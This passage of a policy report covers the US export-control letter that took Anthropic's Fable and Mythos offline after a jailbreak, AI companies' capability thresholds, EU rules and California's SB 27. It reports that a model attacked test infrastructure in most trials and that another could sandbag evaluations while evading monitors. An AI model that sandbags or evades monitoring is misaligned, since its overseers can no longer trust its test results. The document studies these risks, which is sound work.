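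Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable, released on 9 June, had strong safeguards against this use and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and had it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

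### What the letter required

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

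Lutnick told Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not literally order a shutdown. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but gave no reason for the restriction and no end date.

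In export law, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter let Americans keep using Fable but barred even a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. If 100 million users were foreign, a hurried check that caught 99.9 percent of them would still have let in 100,000, and each could have counted as a violation.

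Regulating by nationality was also odd if the danger was a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a ban on foreign employees could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from working on the repair.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government published no technical finding. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration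 of an exploit.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter. But even if its account is right, the government could have had a reason to worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, so a small flaw in them might have been a sign of larger ones. Anthropic responds that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argues that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models for narrow jailbreaks would have to withdraw every model.

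In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He said such assessments were the job of the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No other department had conducted a review of the order, and he said the rules did not require one.

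### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned "diversion risks", the danger that a model will reach the wrong users, and concluded that Anthropic had suitable safeguards. Fable stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

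In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic also promised to give the government staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Nobody has publicly explained which of these steps the government considered necessary.

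### A power designed for sensitive exports

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 statute, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation.

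The department had often used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, including Britons and Canadians.

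It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

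The government's best reply may be that rivals could distill Fable, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training their own models on them. A Chinese company could acquire some of Fable's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that export law covers individual answers if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

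No court has settled this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose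 those partners. The order states that the section containing these provisions does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, but on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

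The agencies finished the framework on time or nearly so, but the government has not published it. Officials gave the leading AI companies an overview in August. According to Axios, as quoted by Techdirt, the officials would not reveal the testing criteria or which models the framework covers, although it reportedly excludes open models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

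### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right say the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration decides what standards the models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing". OpenAI's limited launch came two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, and the critics infer that OpenAI limited it in response.

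The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the text of the executive order supports this. The order doesn't contradict the Anthropic letter, because the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order and Lutnick used a different law. Just Security points out that compulsory licensing would in any case need a statutory basis.

But officials' statements make the voluntary label hard to accept. Asked in July whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

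A developer can still legally release a model in the United States without a licence or anyone's permission. But if officials can withdraw permission three days after launch, a company with a major product at stake is in much the same position as if it had needed their approval first. An ordinary licence would even have some advantages, because the company would know the criteria and could rely on the result. The US and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, but this didn't protect Anthropic.

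| Question | The letter of 12 June | The voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Anthropic alone | Nobody formally; aimed at developers of "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director identifies |
| What triggers the duty? | Giving a foreign person access to either model; no published test for when the government will impose such a duty | A developer's decision to take part, or a request from officials |
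| What must they do, and by when? | Get a licence first, with immediate effect | Give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners |
| How can an outsider check? | See whether the models are offline; no way to check the government's reasons | No way to check, since both the text and the test are secret |
| What follows a breach? | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty, but a public reminder that export controls are available |
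| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for switching off the models; no for sorting users by nationality at short notice or preventing every jailbreak | Yes for testing hacking abilities; outsiders can't judge the classified test |

### Speed, secrecy and the missing test

There is a reasonable case for a power like this. A jailbreak can spread online in hours, while ordinary regulation takes months. Publishing the exact weakness that worries the government could help attackers find it, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Outside the administration, Christakis acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have answered a legitimate security threat, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same.

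These arguments justify acting quickly and keeping technical details secret, but not giving Anthropic only verbal evidence or keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who decides, how soon a second official must review the decision and where a company can contest it, without revealing anything useful to a hacker. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian asks for roughly this, along with a stated threshold and written reasons. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had used an earlier version of Mythos to fix 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox, so he also had a practical reason to want the models back.

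Krikorian also objects that similar abilities were available elsewhere. In a simulated attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and the earlier Mythos in three. More than 80 security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, adding that the withdrawal took tools away from defenders. The simulation is weak evidence about Mythos 5, however, because it tested a predecessor, and ten tries are too few to rank two models. Krikorian accepts that the order may have gained some time.

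Secrecy also does political damage. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still fighting over the label in court when the June letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but without a published standard the government can't show that it would have treated another company the same way.

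In Kaplow's terms, the government applied a standard, but it hasn't explained what the standard required. The next developer knows only that officials accepted a package that included a classifier that blocked one technique more than 99 percent of the time. That figure is hard to judge. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch the attempts.

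Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A government could adopt such a scale and publish the score at which it will intervene. It would need its own testers to assign the scores, since a developer whose model is at risk of withdrawal has an incentive to score a jailbreak low. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department instead use an existing category of the export-control list to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

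## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

When the US government forced Fable and Mythos offline, it had no published test for how dangerous a model must be before officials step in. The leading AI companies have been writing such tests for themselves since 2023. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability defined in advance, and promise that if a model reaches one, the company will put a set of safeguards in place before going further. Some companies have also promised to stop if they can't provide those safeguards.

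Capability thresholds appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. A company that expects no dangerous models for 20 years loses little by promising to be careful when one appears. But the company needs a test that can detect the dangerous capability, and it has to work out the safeguards before a model with that capability arrives, and both have turned out to be hard.

### The first frameworks

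Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at ASL-3, for example, could substantially help someone plan a catastrophic attack, so it needed better protection against theft and misuse than a model at ASL-2. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

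OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and also sets lower "alert thresholds", because a model might otherwise cross a critical level between rounds of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

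Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum concedes that its members can find it hard to set capability thresholds and to test for them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. (A hardened system is one whose owner has removed the obvious weaknesses and added extra defences.)

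This threshold is much more specific than "dangerous", but OpenAI still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Nobody can test a model by letting it attack real power grids, so the company relies on substitutes, such as sets of known software flaws, simulated networks and experts who work with the model on real programs in a laboratory.

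Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Outside testers may supply evidence but have no vote.

OpenAI can't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model, since a model that good at hacking could do damage from inside the laboratory. The April 2025 version of the framework defined the Critical threshold in some detail but not the safeguards for it, and it also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified those safeguards.

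### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI's models quickly got better at hacking. On one set of exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, and six months later it had a model that might be Critical.

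| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
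| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | The British government's AI Security Institute publishes its own results for both models |

OpenAI slowed its development partly because of a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. That pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the threshold as reasons for the slowdown.

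Whether this counted as the halt required by the framework depends on how one reads the text, which applied the halt to a model that "reaches" the threshold. For 25 days OpenAI's position was that Astra might have reached it. During that time the company continued smaller-scale work, wrote the missing safeguards and restarted its largest run. By the time it said that Astra was Critical, it could also say that the safeguards were ready. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion. But a company that chooses when to declare that a model has reached the threshold also chooses when its duty to stop begins, and in this case the duty began when little reason to stop remained.

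### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

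Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found a way to take over a computer when the browser opened a web file, and separately a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system. These results are impressive, but they cover two kinds of software and the definition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra performed much like its predecessor, Sol. It scored 100 percent to Sol's 94 on simulated network attacks, and 52 percent to Sol's 51 on evading detection. It would have been hard to predict from those two scores alone that OpenAI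 would place a threshold between the two models.

The AI Security Institute's test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful attack typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

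Twelve successes in 12 tries give 95 percent confidence that the true success rate under the test conditions is above about 78 percent. But those conditions favoured the model. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test is therefore good evidence of the model's ability, which the threshold concerns, but weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version.

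A government laboratory using its own test broadly agreed with the company, which is reassuring, but its results appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The institute could have said so if it had disagreed, but it had no power to change the rating.

### What the safeguards had to achieve

OpenAI had to guard against criminals who might misuse Astra and against Astra acting without permission. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Separate classifiers are meant to catch some of the rest, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

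For the second risk, OpenAI recreated the July situation by giving models very hard hacking puzzles and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it automatically. In internal use, monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company under pressure would have an incentive to reduce it.

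A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is better than 59 percent, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether these safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. The framework sets no required rate and does not specify how much the other layers may compensate for a weak one.

One finding also casts doubt on thresholds in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught. The testers had asked for this, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But a threshold works only if a model shows the abilities it has, so a low score, unlike a high one, increasingly needs a further argument that the model was trying.

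### Rewriting the promises

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after saying that a model might have reached the framework's highest level. Most of the document dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wants the new version to combine safeguards for training and release, which is sensible because the July attack happened before any release.

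OpenAI had changed the promise once before. Under the 2023 version, it rated each model again after adding safeguards, and only a model that then scored "high" or below could "be developed further". The 2025 version replaced the second rating with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement and clearer guidance. The change may have made the guidance clearer for OpenAI's staff, but it removed a rating that outsiders could have asked to see. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change publicly.

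Anthropic changed its commitment more. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are about the hardest thieves to guard against. But a company that loosens a requirement a week before it has to meet it will struggle to convince people that it didn't fit the requirement to the security it already had.

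The larger revision came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The policy had always been voluntary, but this version dropped the earlier promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly when it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

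Anthropic has replaced the fixed levels with safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. It lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt separately from its own commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure and the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company might be unable to meet the security requirements of the highest levels on its own. It also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told *Time* magazine that giving up clear thresholds risked a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that triggers alarm.

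Both have a point. A promise the company no longer expects to keep is worth little, and withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it. But the argument about careless rivals is strongest when several companies are closely matched, which is also when each is most tempted to skip a safeguard. Google DeepMind's framework has likewise described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which lose much of their value if others don't adopt them. All three companies thus make part of their promise depend on what their competitors do, which capability tests can't measure.

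### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a major training run. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

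No published threshold triggered the delay. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says only that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had, so the delay is hard to check. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

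Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

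The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this. The estimate is so low because only pretraining stops, while Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose much of its lead without postponing dangerous capabilities by much.

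The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress. The group's median estimate is a delay of about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates come from one model, their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

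A simple example explains these numbers. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the old model does as much research as the new one would in seven days, so the company loses seven days. If it trains three more generations, it loses 21. The losses add up over several models, but no single wait matters much because the previous model is never far behind.

The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. A tool that a safety researcher builds with the new model during the waiting period might be just as useful to a colleague who trains models. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check the logs to see whether the company had waited, which nobody outside could otherwise tell.

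### The European version

In Europe, such a framework is now part of how companies comply with the law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice describes how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

A company that signs must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies. Within five business days after that, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can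 already do, so that the company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a model that capable.

The code also allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might miss. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but contains no such condition. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the California law, but the document also shows the influence of the European code. It covers the same four risks and has a section called "Systemic risk acceptance determination", a term taken from the code.

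Companies still write their own tiers and judge their own results. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, with the access described earlier, but a company can skip this if it searches early, finds nobody qualified and tells the AI Office. Because good evaluators are scarce, that exception could matter.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report due |
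|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The second row would seemingly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's rules, but OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack in Europe. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release, and the main model in that attack was a research prototype.

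The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

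These powers let someone outside the company decide whether "acceptable" was a reasonable conclusion, which the voluntary frameworks never did. But the AI Office will face the same difficulty as the companies. Lifland argues that with current risk assessment, a government can't block a model for being too risky without making contested judgement calls. He still wants governments to have that power, because he trusts companies less to weigh their profits against public safety, but he would rather rely on limits that are easier to measure.

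| Question | Voluntary company frameworks | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The company that writes the framework | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, if they sign; others must comply with the AI Act in another way |
| What triggers the duty? | The company's own finding that a model has reached a threshold, or may have | Having a model that qualifies; then each release, major change or serious incident |
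| What must they do, and by when? | Add safeguards before release, and at OpenAI's Critical level during development; few fixed dates | Adopt a framework within four weeks of notification; proceed only if the risks are acceptable; report incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| How can an outsider check? | Read the company's reports, or test the model if invited | The AI Office can read the full documents and test the model; independent evaluators normally take part |
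| What follows a breach? | Bad publicity, unless a law such as SB 53 makes the framework binding | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaching the AI Act, and orders to restrict or recall a model |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for showing that a model has a dangerous ability; only in part for ruling one out or judging whether safeguards are enough | The same |

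## Capping computing power for AI research: California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the same day as the ASSURE Act. SB 27 aims to limit how fast AI companies can make their models more capable. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. These limits are based on computer chips and calendar days, which a regulator can count without first deciding how dangerous a model is.

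### Who is bound, and to what

The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues describe this as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The ASSURE Act's heavier duties start at a tenth of that spending.

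Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, and that nobody specified which five. The bill's definition doesn't limit coverage to five companies, so a sixth would be subject to the limits once it met both conditions.

From 1 April 2027, these companies could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Agents matter because a company whose AI does research can use extra chips much as it would use extra staff.

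The deployment lag would start on the same date. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is similar.

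The lag restarts whenever the weights change. Suppose it is 30 days and a company updates its best model every two weeks. Under a literal reading of the rule, the model would never be old enough to use. The company would presumably freeze one copy for its researchers and keep training another, so the researchers would always work with a version at least 30 days old.

The companies would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports". These would describe what their models can do, how much surveyed employees say AI speeds up their work, and how the companies divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and serving customers.

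California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would gain much broader powers in July 2027. It could tighten the limits on research compute, delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate research, and require that a minimum share of compute go to risk mitigation, according to Newsweek. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to limits on the speed of AI progress and even absolute limits on capability. The office would review the cap and the lag every quarter. Before acting, it would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

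### Three missing numbers

The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap, the length of the lag, or the percentage of revenue used to calculate the largest fines.

| Question | SB 27, as introduced |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations |
| What triggers the duty? | Meeting both conditions; for the lag, a change to a frontier model's weights |
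| What must they do, and by when? | From 1 April 2027, keep research to at most [blank] percent of compute, and wait [blank] before using a new model for frontier research; publish monthly reports |
| How can an outsider check? | Read the monthly reports; independent verification starts only on 1 October 2028 |
| What follows a breach? | Court orders, and fines per violation per day of up to $1 million or [blank] percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater; only the attorney general can enforce them |
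| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for counting chips and days; no agreed way to measure the share of compute that goes to research |

Nobody can say how strict SB 27 is without the first two numbers. A cap of 95 percent might change nothing, while a cap of 10 percent would end most frontier research at the companies it covers. A lag of two days would hardly affect a company, but a lag of six months could leave its researchers a full generation behind its customers.

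California's legislature can fill in these blanks with numbers before it votes, and the Office of Emergency Services can adjust the cap and the lag later. The EU's reliability rule, by contrast, became law before anyone had settled what "appropriate" meant. The bill is therefore more concrete in structure than most of the laws described so far, but its supporters and opponents can't yet say how much time it would gain or what it would cost.

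The size of the fine, which the bill leaves blank, also matters. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue exceeds the cap every day for a year, and a court counts each day as one violation. At $1 million per violation, the company would owe $365 million, less than 1 percent of its revenue, and might choose to pay rather than comply. At 0.1 percent of annual revenue per violation, it would owe $40 million a day, or $14.6 billion over the year.

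SB 27's April start date is ambitious, because most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them. The bill would have to pass as an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and be signed by the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra.

### Why limit the inputs

SB 27 is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. A company might then have less and less time to notice and fix problems, just as its models become harder to control. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which is one of the bill's sponsors, said online that the full version of this process could begin in 2027.

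A law could instead forbid AI research that has become dangerously fast, but someone would have to measure that speed and decide what speed is dangerous. Experience with capability thresholds suggests that they might do so late. Chips and electricity are easier to find, and an AI system can't do research without them.

Becker also blames competition. At the bill's launch, he said, "The race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they can't risk falling behind. A legal limit addresses this better than a voluntary one, since a company that slows down knows its main American rivals must too.

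### How much of the research AI already does

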